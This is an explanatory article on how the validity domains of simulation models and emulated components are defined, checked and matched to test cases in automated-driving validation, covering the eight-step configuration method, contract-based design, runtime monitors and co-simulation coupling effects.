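# Validity domains of simulation models and emulated components in automated-driving tests

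## Real, emulated and simulated parts of a driving test

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do some or all of the driving. Engineers grade such vehicles on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to keep watching the road. From level 3 upwards, the system handles the whole driving task within its intended conditions, and the person at the wheel may do something else. Since no human is watching for the system's mistakes at these levels, the manufacturer has to show before launch that the vehicle drives safely.

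Much of the evidence comes from tests that replace some part of the car, the road or the traffic with a substitute, such as a computer model of the car's motion or an inflatable car. A substitute resembles the original only in some respects and only under some conditions. Its validity domain is the range of conditions in which the resemblance is good enough. Test results from outside that domain are little evidence of how the real vehicle behaves.

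The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules apply well beyond Europe, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reported that the regulation requires manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria.

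### Test cases, and why there are so many

Developers traditionally validate a car by driving it long distances. This is impractical for highly automated vehicles. *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing* (Schütt, Steimle and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of more than six billion test kilometres, and developers would have to start again whenever they changed the system. Most of these kilometres would be uneventful. In scenario-based testing, the usual alternative, developers select the situations that matter and stage them one at a time.

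*Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2021) defines a test case, the unit of such testing, as a concrete scenario plus at least one evaluation criterion. A scenario is a course of events in traffic, from an opening scene onwards, and it is concrete when every quantity in it has a single value. The paper's example concerns adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed or keeps the car's distance from the one ahead. The car travels at 150 km/h in a 3.75 m wide lane of an otherwise empty two-lane highway, on a gentle curve, at 20 °C. Two seconds in, the driver switches the system on with a set speed of 120 km/h. The criterion can be one of the system's requirements, that its average braking must not exceed 3.5 m/s² over any two-second interval. This criterion applies only while the system is active, so hard braking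 by the driver beforehand would not count.

This scenario is one of many in the same example, where the initial speed can range from 80 to 160 km/h, the set speed from 60 to 200 km/h, the lane width from 2.5 to 3.9 m and the temperature from 5 to 35 °C. Each additional quantity multiplies the number of combinations by the number of values the analyst allows for it.

*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) collects counts of possible test cases. Amersbach calculated 10³¹ for one example set of scenarios in the dissertation *Functional Decomposition Approach* (2020), then reduced the number to 1.2 × 10⁸ by testing the functions inside the driving system separately instead of treating the system as one black box. Baumann and colleagues calculated 1.8 × 10³⁷ for an overtaking assistant and reduced the number with a learning algorithm, but did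 not specify how many cases had to remain.

Steimle and colleagues warn against taking these figures at face value because they rest on many assumptions. For example, 31 quantities with ten values each give 10³¹ combinations. With twenty values each, the total is 2³¹ (roughly two billion) times larger, although the traffic is the same. The figures still show the rough scale of the problem. At half a minute per run, a single test car would have to drive nonstop for about 114 years to cover even the reduced 120 million cases, while a thousand computers working in real time would need about six weeks.

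Developers can run a simulated test before any prototype exists, speed it up or slow it down, reuse the models, and let the software crash without hurting anyone. Steimle and colleagues conclude that simulation seems preferable wherever it applies and is good enough.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compared scenario-based testing with mileage-based testing in proof-of-concept statistical models and found that neither is better in all circumstances. It also lists the effect of simulation quality on safety claims among the fundamental questions that remain open.

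### What a test bench has to supply

A test bench is the hardware and software an engineer uses to run a test case, and it may be anything from one desktop computer to a car on a proving ground. Its parts are called elements. A test bench configuration is a particular selection of elements with particular parameter values, and one bench usually offers several. For example, a bench might have two models of how the car moves: a single-track model, which merges the left and right wheels of each axle into one, and a more elaborate double-track model, which keeps them separate. Each model gives a different configuration, and a given test case may be trustworthy on one but not the other.

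To find out what any bench must provide, Steimle and colleagues compared the two extremes, a real test vehicle on a real road and a bench on which everything is simulated, and asked what the driving system exchanges with its surroundings in each. They arrived at ten functions. Each can be real, emulated or simulated, as their examples show:

| Function | Real | Emulated | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
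| Scenery | Real kerb or tree | Artificial kerb or tree | Model of a kerb or tree |
| Road users and other movable objects | Production car | Balloon car or crash target | Vehicle model |
| Weather and light | Natural rain or fog | Artificial rain, watered lane | Rain model |
| Radio communication | Messages from another vehicle | Messages from a development transmitter | Messages from a model |
| Test object | Production control unit | Development control unit | Its software in a development environment |
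| Environment sensors | Production radar | Development radar | Radar model |
| Localisation sensors | Production sensor | Development sensor | Localisation model |
| Vehicle dynamics | Motion of the production car | Motion of another car that behaves equivalently | Vehicle-dynamics model |
| Rest of the vehicle | Production car around the test object | Similar car or hardware | Model of the remaining on-board data traffic |
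| Driver or user | Test driver | Robot that turns the steering wheel | Driver model |

The test object is what the test examines, often an electronic control unit (ECU), the vehicle computer that runs the driving software. Everything else on the bench supplies the test object with realistic inputs.

The middle column is for parts such as the balloon car, which did not fit earlier schemes that sorted parts only into real and simulated. A balloon car is a physical object about the size of a car, but it is not a real car. This hardly matters for the braking system, but it may matter for a radar or a camera, since the signal from a balloon can differ from the signal from sheet metal. Artificial weather also reproduces only some of the real conditions. Watering a lane makes the road wet for the tyres but puts no raindrops between the camera and the car ahead.

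"Real" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. An element is real only if it is the one the developers plan to put in the target vehicle. For example, a prototype driven on a proving ground may have the final control unit but use the previous model of the car and pre-production radar and camera. In the classification of Steimle and colleagues, the vehicle dynamics, the rest of the vehicle and the sensors in this test are all emulated, and each needs the same scrutiny as a computer model.

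### Software, hardware or the whole vehicle in the loop

Engineers name the common mixtures after the part that is not a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), under which fully automated vehicles obtain approval in the EU, defines three of them. In software-in-the-loop testing, the driving software, or a version very close to the final one, runs on general-purpose computers in a simulated world. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the final hardware of a vehicle subsystem runs its final software on a bench, with its inputs and outputs connected to a simulation. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing combines a real car, on a test track or test bed, with a virtual environment, so that the car brakes and swerves for simulated traffic.

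The "loop" is the feedback between the test object and its surroundings. In a closed loop, the simulated traffic responds to what the car does. An open loop has no such feedback. For example, when the system receives a recording of a past drive, the recorded cars do not react to its decisions.

Names such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" and "hardware-in-the-loop" leave a good deal unspecified. The same vehicle-in-the-loop test may include both a balloon car, detected by the real sensors, and a simulated car, detected by sensor models. Two hardware-in-the-loop benches may contain vehicle models of very different quality. There are also intermediate forms between software and hardware, such as the virtual ECU, a program that imitates a control unit so that its code can run on an ordinary computer. Steimle and colleagues therefore reject the older practice of choosing a test method by its type. Whether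 a result can be trusted depends on the specific elements in the configuration.

### Verification, validation, fidelity and credibility

People who discuss such benches often use "verification" and "validation" interchangeably. The European Commission defines verification as determining how far a simulation model complies with the requirements, concepts and equations on which its developers based it. This stage reveals coding mistakes and rounding errors. Validation determines how accurately the model represents reality for its intended use. A single-track model with a simple tyre formula can pass verification because the program solves the formula without error, and still fail validation for an emergency swerve because real tyres do not follow the formula there.

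Developers also use "validation" to mean showing that the vehicle is safe, which causes confusion. Schütt and colleagues therefore separate the quality of the driving system from the quality of the simulation, which they divide into the quality of the models and the quality of the scenarios. A bad result may come from the driving system, the models or the scenarios.

Fidelity is how closely a model matches the original. The level a test needs depends on what is being tested, so a photorealistic street does not improve a test of brake pressure. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on systems that assist a driver who remains responsible, calls for manufacturers to provide evidence of the level of fidelity their simulation models require and to explain why the remaining gap between simulation and reality is acceptable for the test objective.

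Credibility is the widest of the four and concerns whether others may rely on the simulation for a decision. The European Commission divides it into five properties: what the simulation can do and at what risk, how accurately it reproduces the target data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the system and its operating conditions. Credibility therefore depends on people and documentation as well as numerical results. If a manufacturer cannot trace a result to the version of the model that produced it, an authority has reason to doubt the result even if the model is excellent.

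### Why "sufficiently valid"

The specialist literature avoids calling a model simply valid. One research group at Braunschweig changed its wording in this way within two years. *A Method for Classifying Test Bench Configurations in a Scenario-Based Test Approach* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2019) refers to "valid" results and defines emulated and simulated elements as behaving identically to the real part. In 2021, Steimle and colleagues wrote "sufficiently valid" and required only functionally equivalent behaviour, at the element's interfaces and for its intended purpose.

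The phrase comes from the simulation theorist Osman Balci, and the reasoning behind it from Averill Law, author of a standard textbook on simulation. Law argues that absolute validity is neither possible nor desirable for a simulation model. Developers keep the attributes that seem relevant to the model's purpose and drop the others. A model that kept everything would be slow and expensive to no benefit. The single-track model may be enough for a car that follows its lane and brakes gently, but a violent lane change may require the double-track model, which takes longer to compute.

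A claim that a model is valid is incomplete unless it specifies a purpose and someone has judged the model against that purpose. The claim also needs to include the caveat that this judgement may not hold for the next test case.

### What a misleading test costs

A test bench can give false confidence, when the vehicle passes in simulation but would fail on the road, or a false alarm, when it fails in simulation but would pass on the road.

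*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) searched for dangerous cases in simulation, then staged a selection on a real track with a real car running the Apollo driving software. Two of the selected tests had failed in simulation. Over eight track runs of those two, the car broke the safety requirement five times and hit the pedestrian dummy once, after braking and then repeatedly creeping forward while the pedestrian hesitated. These runs showed that the simulation had found real faults.

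The simulation predicted distances less reliably. In the first run of another test, which had been safe in simulation, the car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian, although the simulation had predicted 5.85 m. The simulation therefore gave false confidence, or came very close to doing so.

The three track runs that ended safely although the simulation had predicted failure look like false alarms, but the evidence for that is weaker because track results also varied between runs. In one test case, the smallest distance ranged from about 3 m to 14 m. With so much variation and so few runs, a safe run on the track cannot show that the simulation was wrong to predict danger.

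A false alarm wastes engineering time and, at worst, leads a team to retune a sound vehicle to suit a faulty model. But it tends to come to light, because engineers investigate failures and can repeat them on a track. False confidence is harder to detect because nobody will repeat 120 million passed tests with a real car, so an error that turns a failure into a pass can remain unnoticed until the vehicle is on public roads.

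Who or what decides that a part of the bench is good enough to replace the real one, and under which conditions does that decision hold?

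## What a validity domain is and how a test case is matched to it

*A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (Braun, Steimle and colleagues, 2024) defines a simulation model's validity domain as all the operating conditions in which the model is sufficiently valid. Operating conditions concern the model's inputs, meaning everything it receives from the rest of the test bench, such as steering and braking commands or the grip of the road. The model is sufficiently valid if the difference between its output and that of the real part, measured with a validity metric, stays within an acceptance threshold.

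A model's validity domain is the set of operating conditions x for which d(M(x), R(x)) ≤ ε, where M(x) is the model's output, R(x) is the real part's output, d is the metric and ε is the threshold. The threshold is part of the definition because a larger ε gives the same model a larger domain. "Valid up to 3 m/s²" therefore means little unless the output and the acceptable error are also given.

In *Exploring Validity Frames in Practice* (2020), Van Mierlo, Oakes and colleagues compared a resistor with its simplest model, Ohm's law, in which current is proportional to voltage. A real resistor heats up as current flows, and at some point it stops following this law. With the surroundings at 50 °C, they measured the current at a series of voltages and ran the model from 0 to 100 V. The model stayed within tolerance up to 48.1 V.

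They then used such simple models to design a filter, a circuit that weakens signals below about 460 Hz. A search program combined a resistor, a capacitor and a coil into a circuit whose simulated behaviour matched the requirement almost perfectly. When they built the circuit, its measured behaviour clearly differed from the simulation. The current through the resistor was too high for the simple model, and the specification included frequencies at which the model was unusable. After they gave the program the validity limits and more detailed resistor models, it produced a more elaborate circuit whose measured and simulated behaviour agreed. The first simulation's output had shown no sign of a problem, so an engineer could have found it only by comparing the conditions in the circuit with those for which the resistor model was valid.

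### From experimental frames to validity frames

Simulation theorists have attached conditions to models since the 1970s. Under a 1979 definition of validation, which Mertens and Denil quote, a model need only be accurate "within its domain of applicability". Also in the 1970s, Bernard Zeigler introduced the experimental frame, a specification of the conditions under which someone observes a system or experiments with it. According to *Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication* (2023), a frame consists of a generator that produces the inputs, a transducer that analyses the outputs, and an acceptor that checks whether the experimental conditions hold. In a driving test, the generator would supply the other car's manoeuvre, the transducer would calculate the smallest gap between the cars, and the acceptor would check, for example, that the speed stayed in the intended range.

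Joachim Denil, Hans Vangheluwe and colleagues at the University of Antwerp developed this into the validity frame. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames* (Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the set of contexts in which a model can replace the system for questions about chosen properties. Van Mierlo and colleagues' version also records how those contexts were established: the properties of interest, the influencing factors (features of the surroundings that affect the model but that it does not control), the experiments, and the procedure for comparing results. *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames* (Biglari and Denil, 2023) adds the simulator or the computer on which the model runs.

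Braun and colleagues use the term "validity domain" for the part of a validity frame that lists the conditions under which a model is valid. Engineers need the rest of the frame when the model changes, because they cannot repeat the comparison that produced the ranges from the ranges alone. *Validity frame-enabled model-based engineering processes*, by Van Acker and colleagues, makes the related point that engineers can reason about validity later only if someone recorded it explicitly at design time.

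A validity domain can include conditions that are not numerical ranges. In a 2023 paper by Biglari and Denil, a car has to predict where neighbouring cars will be before it changes lane on a highway. One model calculates each neighbour's position from its speed and acceleration, and another ignores acceleration and needs less computation. Both models are based on the neighbours staying in their lanes, so neither is valid once the car ahead switches on its indicator. A third model, which needs much more computation, also simulates the other drivers' lane changes. In the simulations, the car stayed in its lane when the car ahead was signalling and changed lane otherwise. An indicator light is easy to overlook in a specification made up of speeds and distances.

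### Why a box of ranges can mislead

The simplest way to write down a domain is to give each quantity a minimum and a maximum. With two quantities the domain is a rectangle, with three it is a box, and with more it is a higher-dimensional box. Engineers like this form because it is easy to check. A test fits if every value it needs lies between the limits for that quantity.

But the quantities often interact. Lateral (sideways) acceleration grows with the square of the speed, so a car on a curve with a radius of 300 m has about 0.2 m/s² at 30 km/h and 3.7 m/s² at 120 km/h. If a vehicle model is good up to 3 m/s², its limit is a curved line on a plot of speed against curvature. A box that includes both 120 km/h and 300 m bends contains conditions in which the model is wrong, and shrinking the box to avoid them excludes slow, tight turns in which the model is fine. Similarly, the resistor's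 limit of 48.1 V holds only at 50 °C.

Stating the limits directly as accelerations helps, but does not remove the problem. Suppose a model's stated domain is ±8 m/s² sideways and ±8 m/s² lengthwise. This domain includes braking at 8 m/s² while cornering at 8 m/s², a total of 11.3 m/s². Tyres share their grip between braking and cornering, and ordinary road tyres on dry asphalt manage roughly 10 m/s² in total. A car on such tyres cannot reach that combination, so a test team has no measurements to check the model against there.

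Even within the conditions a real car can reach, measurements rarely cover the corners of the box, where every quantity is at its minimum or maximum. A box with ten quantities has 1,024 corners and one with twenty has more than a million, while a measurement campaign often varies one quantity at a time. Van Mierlo and colleagues, for example, plot the resistor model's limit against temperature and, separately, against frequency, so neither curve gives the limit for a hot resistor at a high frequency.

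A validity domain can also have holes, which are conditions within its overall ranges where the simulator is unreliable. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, studied a truck that reverses to a loading dock by itself while a camera fixed at the dock watches for people behind it. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, lets users put the sun at any compass direction and height, so a domain defined only by ranges for these two settings would include every position. But they judged CARLA unreliable when a low sun near the edge of the camera's view causes glare in the lens, so they added an exception that lowers its rating when the sun is no more than 10° above the horizon and its compass direction is between 116° and 136°. They knew to look there because the camera was fixed and glare is a familiar problem, but this approach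 can't exclude a hole that nobody suspects.

Automatic searches for the edge of a validity domain can miss invalid regions inside it. Biglari and Denil (2025), in *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)*, start with one condition in which a simple model works and one in which it fails, test the point halfway between them, and keep halving the interval until they locate the boundary. This assumes that the valid region is in one piece, so the search would never test a second invalid pocket further inside. They also note that simple halving does not scale well to many quantities.

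They use an unusual criterion, counting a simple model as valid wherever it leads to the same lane-change decision as a detailed model, even if the predicted paths differ. This avoids rejecting a model for errors that don't change the decision. But the region they find applies only to the decision software they tested, and an error that didn't affect that version could affect a new one. They did one case study and used the detailed model as their reference instead of real traffic, so any error in the detailed model carries over into the result.

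Engineers can use physical reasoning to fill some of the gaps between measurements. The same paper cites a study of a heavy machine that failed to brake safely at 15,220 kg on a 19° slope. Because more weight and more slope always make braking harder, engineers can conclude without further tests that a heavier machine or a steeper slope would fail too. A successful test at 22,330 kg on a 6° slope likewise covers lighter machines on gentler slopes. This reasoning does not work for glare, which can get worse and then better again as the sun moves.

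In *Validity Frames for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), Biglari, Denil and Gomes suggest measuring how far new conditions lie from the experiments used to validate the model, and using that distance to judge how much to trust it, instead of drawing a yes-or-no boundary. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, could estimate the distance quickly because it reproduces unfamiliar inputs badly. This approach handles irregularly shaped domains better than a box does, but someone still has to choose the largest acceptable distance.

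### Eight steps from a test case to a test bench

A test case also has a domain, the required validity domain, which is the range of conditions each element must cover. Steimle and colleagues proposed an eight-step method for comparing this domain with each element's own validity domain and choosing a test bench configuration. Experts currently have to supply both domains by judgement.

Their worked example is a cut-in. The test object is the production control unit of a highway chauffeur, a level 3 highway driving system. The car under test travels at 120 km/h, and a second car overtakes it at 130 km/h. The second car's rear bumper starts 3 m behind the front bumper of the car under test. The second car begins to change into that car's lane once it is 20 m ahead, a little over eight seconds later. The test is passed if there is no collision, meaning the distance to every other object stays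 above 0 m. A software-in-the-loop bench, a hardware-in-the-loop bench and a test vehicle are available.

The hardware-in-the-loop bench offers both the single-track and the double-track model of the car's motion. Steimle and colleagues chose all the accelerations and costs below to illustrate the method and did not measure them.

| Step | Task | Cut-in example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the benches that can run the test object | The software-in-the-loop bench drops out because a real control unit cannot connect to it |
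| 2 | Compare each element's validity domain with the required one | The test should need ±0.5 m/s² sideways and −2 to 0.5 m/s² lengthwise. The single-track model (±3 sideways, ±6 lengthwise) and the double-track model (±8 for both) qualify |
| 3 | Combine the qualifying elements, allowing for coupling effects | Three configurations: the hardware bench with either model, and the test vehicle |
| 4 | Work out the cost of each configuration | 3 with the single-track model, 4 with the double-track model, 8 for the test vehicle |
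| 5 | Choose the cheapest | The hardware bench with the single-track model |
| 6 | Run the test | The car changes lane instead of braking gently |
| 7 | Check whether any element left its domain | Lateral acceleration reached 3.5 m/s², and the model's limit is 3. The engineer discards the result |
| 8 | Correct the required domain and return to step 2 | The test now needs ±3.5 m/s² sideways. The single-track model no longer qualifies, and a rerun with the double-track model stays inside its domain |

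To calculate the cost in step 4, the engineer rates each element on criteria such as time and money and takes a weighted sum of the ratings, with weights that add up to 1. The cost of a configuration is the sum of its elements' costs. In the example, time and money have equal weight.

Steps 7 and 8 are necessary because the required domain depends on what the car will do, which the test is meant to find out. For example, an analyst who expects gentle braking may write down ±0.5 m/s², but the software may swerve instead. Steimle and colleagues mention that one could allow for every extreme reaction in step 2, but this would force engineers to use detailed models for every test, and they would lose the benefit of models that need less computation.

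In the example, starting with the single-track model takes 3 units of computing effort, plus another 4 if the test leaves that model's validity domain and has to be rerun with the double-track model. Starting with the double-track model takes 4. Starting with the single-track model therefore takes less effort on average as long as fewer than one test in four leaves the domain. That may well be true of a catalogue of ordinary highway driving, but probably not of a catalogue of near-collisions, in which hard swerves are common.

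Under the strict rule in step 7, the engineer discards the result whether the car passed or failed. The value of 3.5 m/s² is also doubtful because the single-track model calculated it outside its validity domain. A better model might give 3.2 or 4 m/s² for the same manoeuvre. The new requirement in step 8 is therefore only an improved guess, and the rerun needs its own check.

If the bench had no double-track model, the method would select the test vehicle. If no bench qualified, the method would stop, because Steimle and colleagues did not include developing new models.

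A required domain can also grow because developers extend the surroundings in which the system may operate. *Virtual Validation of an Automated Lane-Keeping System* (2021) describes simulations of a system that keeps a car in its lane on a motorway, which UN rules then limited to 60 km/h. A second version also had to follow the shifted lanes typical of construction zones. This introduced sideways manoeuvres, so the vehicle model had to match the real car more closely.

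### Validity domains as contracts

Completing the eight steps by hand is feasible for a few dozen tests. To let a computer do the comparison, Braun and colleagues borrowed the design contract from software engineering, which specifies what a component needs from its surroundings and what it delivers. One advantage is that users can rely on a simulation model without knowing its inner workings, which helps because they often work in a different team or company from the people who built it.

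A contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A limits the component's surroundings, and the guarantee G limits the component's behavior. Both are sets of runs, where a run is the complete record of how every variable changes over time in one simulation. A model satisfies its contract if every possible run of the model that lies in A also lies in G. For a simulation model, A specifies the operating conditions and G the accuracy, so the whole contract expresses the validity domain.

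Braun and colleagues mention a bicycle model, which is another name for the single-track model, and a more expensive multi-body model, but give no numbers. The ranges from the cut-in example can stand in for them, with invented figures for accuracy:

| Contract | Assumption (lateral acceleration) | Guarantee (error in the distance to the other car) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-track model | within ±3 m/s² | at most 0.2 m |
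| Double-track model | within ±8 m/s² | at most 0.2 m |
| Test case, car expected to brake | within ±0.5 m/s² | at most 0.3 m |
| Test case, after the lane change | within ±3.5 m/s² | at most 0.3 m |

The accelerations here are shorthand for the conditions that lead to them. In the theory, an assumption may not restrict anything the component itself produces, and a vehicle model produces the lateral acceleration. A proper contract would therefore restrict the steering and braking commands, the starting speed and the road grip.

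The test case has its own contract. Its assumption contains the scenario's operating conditions, and its guarantee contains the accuracy the evaluation criterion needs. To find out whether a model suits the test, the computer checks whether the model's contract refines the test case's contract. One contract refines another if its assumption is at least as wide and its guarantee at least as strict. In symbols, (A₂, G₂) refines (A₁, G₁) if A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁.

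The single-track model passes this check for the first version of the test, because ±3 contains ±0.5 and its error of 0.2 m is within 0.3 m. It fails for the version with the lane change, because ±3 does not contain ±3.5, while the double-track model passes. A double-track model with an error of up to 0.5 m would fail both versions because of that error, even though its range is wide enough for both.

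Braun and colleagues suggest choosing the required accuracy so that the verdict stays the same for every value the error allows. If the simulated cars never come closer than 2 m, an error of 0.3 m cannot change the verdict on whether they collide, but if they come within 0.2 m, it can. They say it is an open question how to derive such guarantees in a form that outsiders find credible.

A simulation contains many models, so their contracts have to be combined. The computer first checks that data types and physical units match and that no variable has more than one source. It then forms the parallel composition of the contracts. The combined guarantee is G₁ ∩ G₂, meaning that both guarantees hold. The combined assumption is (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), where ¬ means "everything outside". Because of the second term, the surroundings only have to satisfy the parts of the assumptions that the models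 don't already guarantee for each other.

For example, a vehicle model may assume a braking force that is correct to within 10%, and a brake model may guarantee 5%. When the two are combined, the brake model satisfies that assumption, and the remaining assumptions are mostly about the scenario, such as speed and road surface. If the combined contract refines the contract of the test case, the computer accepts the setup. Otherwise, it tries the next available model. If several setups pass, it chooses the one that needs the least computing time.

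When nothing in the library fits, an operation on contracts called the quotient derives the contract of the missing model from the contract of the test case and the contract of the models already in place. The eight-step method cannot do this. If the brake model has the contract (A₁, G₁) and the test case (A, G), the missing vehicle model may assume A ∩ G₁, meaning the conditions of the test plus the accuracy of the brake model. Whenever that assumption holds, it must guarantee A₁ ∩ G, meaning it must deliver the accuracy that the test needs and must not push the brake model out of its own domain. A developer with this specification knows that ±3.5 m/s² and 0.3 m are enough for this test, and need not build the most detailed model possible.

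This approach needs a good contract for every model and every test case, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that writing them all is a new scaling problem. Domains with holes need conditional logic that their framework does not yet handle, and machine-learning components would need probabilistic contracts. Their example consists of two unnamed components, so how much work the approach would save in practice is unknown.

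The idea also applies to ships. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (2024) describes ongoing research in which the assumptions in a ferry component's contract become requirements for the simulation around it. Simulated components that are not under test must be as accurate as the tested component's contract assumes.

### Detecting an exit from the domain

Step 7 of the method requires detecting when an element has left its domain. Braun and colleagues propose generating monitors from the contracts to do this. A monitor is a small program that checks the values from a run against the conditions of a contract and reports which variable violated a condition and when. In the cut-in example, it would report when the lateral acceleration passed 3 m/s². It can work during the run, so that the bench can abort a useless test early, or afterwards on the recorded data.

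A monitor can only check conditions that someone has written down. If a vehicle model's contract includes no condition about wet roads, the monitor raises no alarm when the simulated road is wet. Braun and colleagues expect this to keep happening, because any formal description of road traffic is incomplete.

They also describe cases in which a programming mistake or an unsuspected hole in the domain makes the model inaccurate even though every stated condition holds. They intend monitors to catch these cases too. That seems optimistic for a purely simulated run, because checking the accuracy directly would require data on what the real car would have done in that same run, and no such measurement exists.

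Errors in one element can also keep another element inside its validity domain. Suppose a radar model detects a car half a second earlier than the real radar would as it cuts in. The simulated car brakes gently and its lateral acceleration never exceeds 0.5 m/s², so the monitor on the vehicle model detects no violation. The real car might detect the danger late and swerve, a manoeuvre for which the single-track model is unsuitable. Only a check on the radar model could reveal the error.

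Van Mierlo and colleagues recorded how quickly the resistor model's error grows beyond its limit. They argue that if the error grows slowly, a system could stay outside the range for a while, depending on whether the application is safety-critical. The eight-step method has no such tolerance, so an acceleration of 3.01 m/s² would invalidate the result just as one of 6 m/s² would. The strict rule is easier to defend in a safety argument, but which tests need a rerun then depends on the exact position of a limit that experts may only have estimated.

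*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies monitors to Autoware, an open-source driving system. The researchers proved safety properties of an abstract model and wanted the proof to carry over to Autoware, so their monitors check whether the software's actual behaviour meets the model's constraints. Two accuracy parameters set how far the behaviour may deviate, and the experiments examine at which values Autoware conforms well. They also test whether the findings still hold with the more accurate vehicle model of AWSIM, a simulator for Autoware.

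### Why valid parts need not make a valid whole

Connecting the elements introduces errors that none of them has alone. Steimle and colleagues call these coupling effects and give delays in exchanging data and numerical errors as examples.

Both arise because engineers usually connect simulation models through co-simulation, in which each model runs its own calculation and passes its results to the others at fixed intervals. Between exchanges, each model works with the last values it received. If the models run on separate computers, the network adds a further delay. At 120 km/h, a brake command that arrives a tenth of a second late lets the car travel another 3.3 m before it starts to slow down. In a cut-in with a gap of 20 m, this can matter more than the difference between the two vehicle models.

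Numerical error can be worse than a delay. For example, a controller may correct a speed error by commanding an acceleration of k times the error, with k = 50 per second, while a vehicle model converts that acceleration into a new speed without rounding. Each is exact on its own. If they exchange values every H seconds, each exchange multiplies the remaining error by 1 − kH, whereas continuous exchange would multiply it by e^(−kH) over the same time.

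| Interval between exchanges | Factor in the co-simulation | Factor with continuous exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 ms | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 40 ms | −1.00 | 0.14 |
| 50 ms | −1.50 | 0.08 |

At an exchange interval of 1 ms, the two agree. At 10 ms, the simulated controller looks better than it is. At 40 ms, the speed oscillates indefinitely, and at 50 ms each swing is 1.5 times as large as the one before. Testing the controller or the vehicle model separately would not have revealed these effects. The interval is therefore as much a part of the test as the other car's speed, so the lane-keeping study lists it in the test case description.

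Small errors in separate models can also combine to change what the driving software does. Suppose the software brakes when the gap is above some value and changes lane when it is below. A radar model and a vehicle model whose errors are each within their thresholds can together move the gap across that value, so the simulated car brakes where the real one would change lane, or the reverse.

Steimle and colleagues see two ways to deal with coupling effects. Engineers could determine the effects in advance and allow for them when assembling a configuration, or they could validate the assembled configuration again as a whole. The researchers knew of no metrics for either approach. The second also loses most of the benefit of separate elements. With three choices for each of ten functions, a team would have 30 elements to validate separately, which can be combined into 59,049 configurations.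 Few teams would use them all, but each one in use would need its own measurements.

Braun and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the connections between models have no effect, though they acknowledge that this is not always true. For future work, they suggest tracking the delays during the simulation or treating a delay as another model with its own contract.

### Attempts to put the methods into practice

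No one appears to have published a trial of the eight-step method or the contract framework on a large catalogue of real test cases. Braun and colleagues named such a trial as the next step. Biglari, Denil and Gomes build on their contracts and describe earlier work in which a monitor stops the use of a fast approximate traffic model on inputs unlike its training data. They too leave combining such contracts across a whole system to future work.

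The open-source prototype that Skoglund and colleagues built for the reversing truck comes closest to a working tool. It starts from a machine-readable description, with some 300 adjustable entries, of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an automated system is supposed to work. They added four ratings from 1 to 3 for how well a test environment protects people from harm, how complex a test it can handle, how faithfully it reproduces the surroundings, and how closely its test object resembles the final product. One form is filled in for the test case and an identical one for the test environment, and a program compares the two entry by entry.

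For the test with a low sun, the program rejected CARLA and accepted a scale-model truck with a real camera. This shows that a computer can do the comparison, including the exception for glare. It is weaker evidence that the answer was right, because the outcome follows from a rating that the researchers had lowered for this situation.

The prototype also has trouble with ranges. For numbers, it checks whether the required value is at most the environment's value. If a bench is valid up to 40 °C, a test at −20 °C passes this check, even if nobody has validated the bench below freezing. Skoglund and colleagues list the handling of both ends of a range among the limitations.

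They also advise using a more reliable environment to repeat any test that comes close to the edge of a validated range. In the cut-in example, a lane change at 2.9 m/s² would then need a second run, even though it would pass the check in step 7.

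## How experts and approval authorities judge validity today

Simulation engineers usually decide from experience whether a part of a test bench is good enough. Steimle and colleagues report that experts choose the models for a test by hand and afterwards compare graphs from the simulation with graphs from a test drive.

Experts do much of the judging before they have any results to plot. To simulate the cut-in, an engineer leaves out whatever seems irrelevant, such as the colour of the other car, which hardly matters to a radar but may matter to a camera. They may set the single-track model's limit at 3 m/s² because its results began to deviate from measurements around that value on an earlier car. They predict that the driving software will brake gently and not swerve, and they assume that a few milliseconds of delay between two computers will do no harm. The eight-step method puts these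 decisions in order, but an expert still has to make them.

Engineers can partly check the assumption about coupling by varying the sampling interval and the solver's tolerances until the result stops changing. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), recommends this check. The check would expose the oscillating speed controller described earlier, but not a delay that the network adds at every interval.

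### What engineers see in a plot

Suppose a real car brakes from 108 km/h at a steady 7.5 m/s² and stops after 4 seconds and 60 m. One model brakes 0.3 m/s² too weakly throughout. Another brakes as hard as the real car but starts 0.16 seconds late. Over the 4 seconds, both have an average error of 0.3 m/s², so they score the same on a metric that uses only the average.

The two simulated curves look quite different on a plot. The first is slightly offset from the measured curve, and the second has its step in the wrong place. An engineer would suspect a wrong vehicle mass or a sloping test track in the first case and a missing brake-system delay in the second. The difference also matters for safety, because the first model stops 2.5 m too late and the second 4.8 m too late. A metric that treats timing separately would distinguish them, but someone has to realise that timing matters before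 choosing it.

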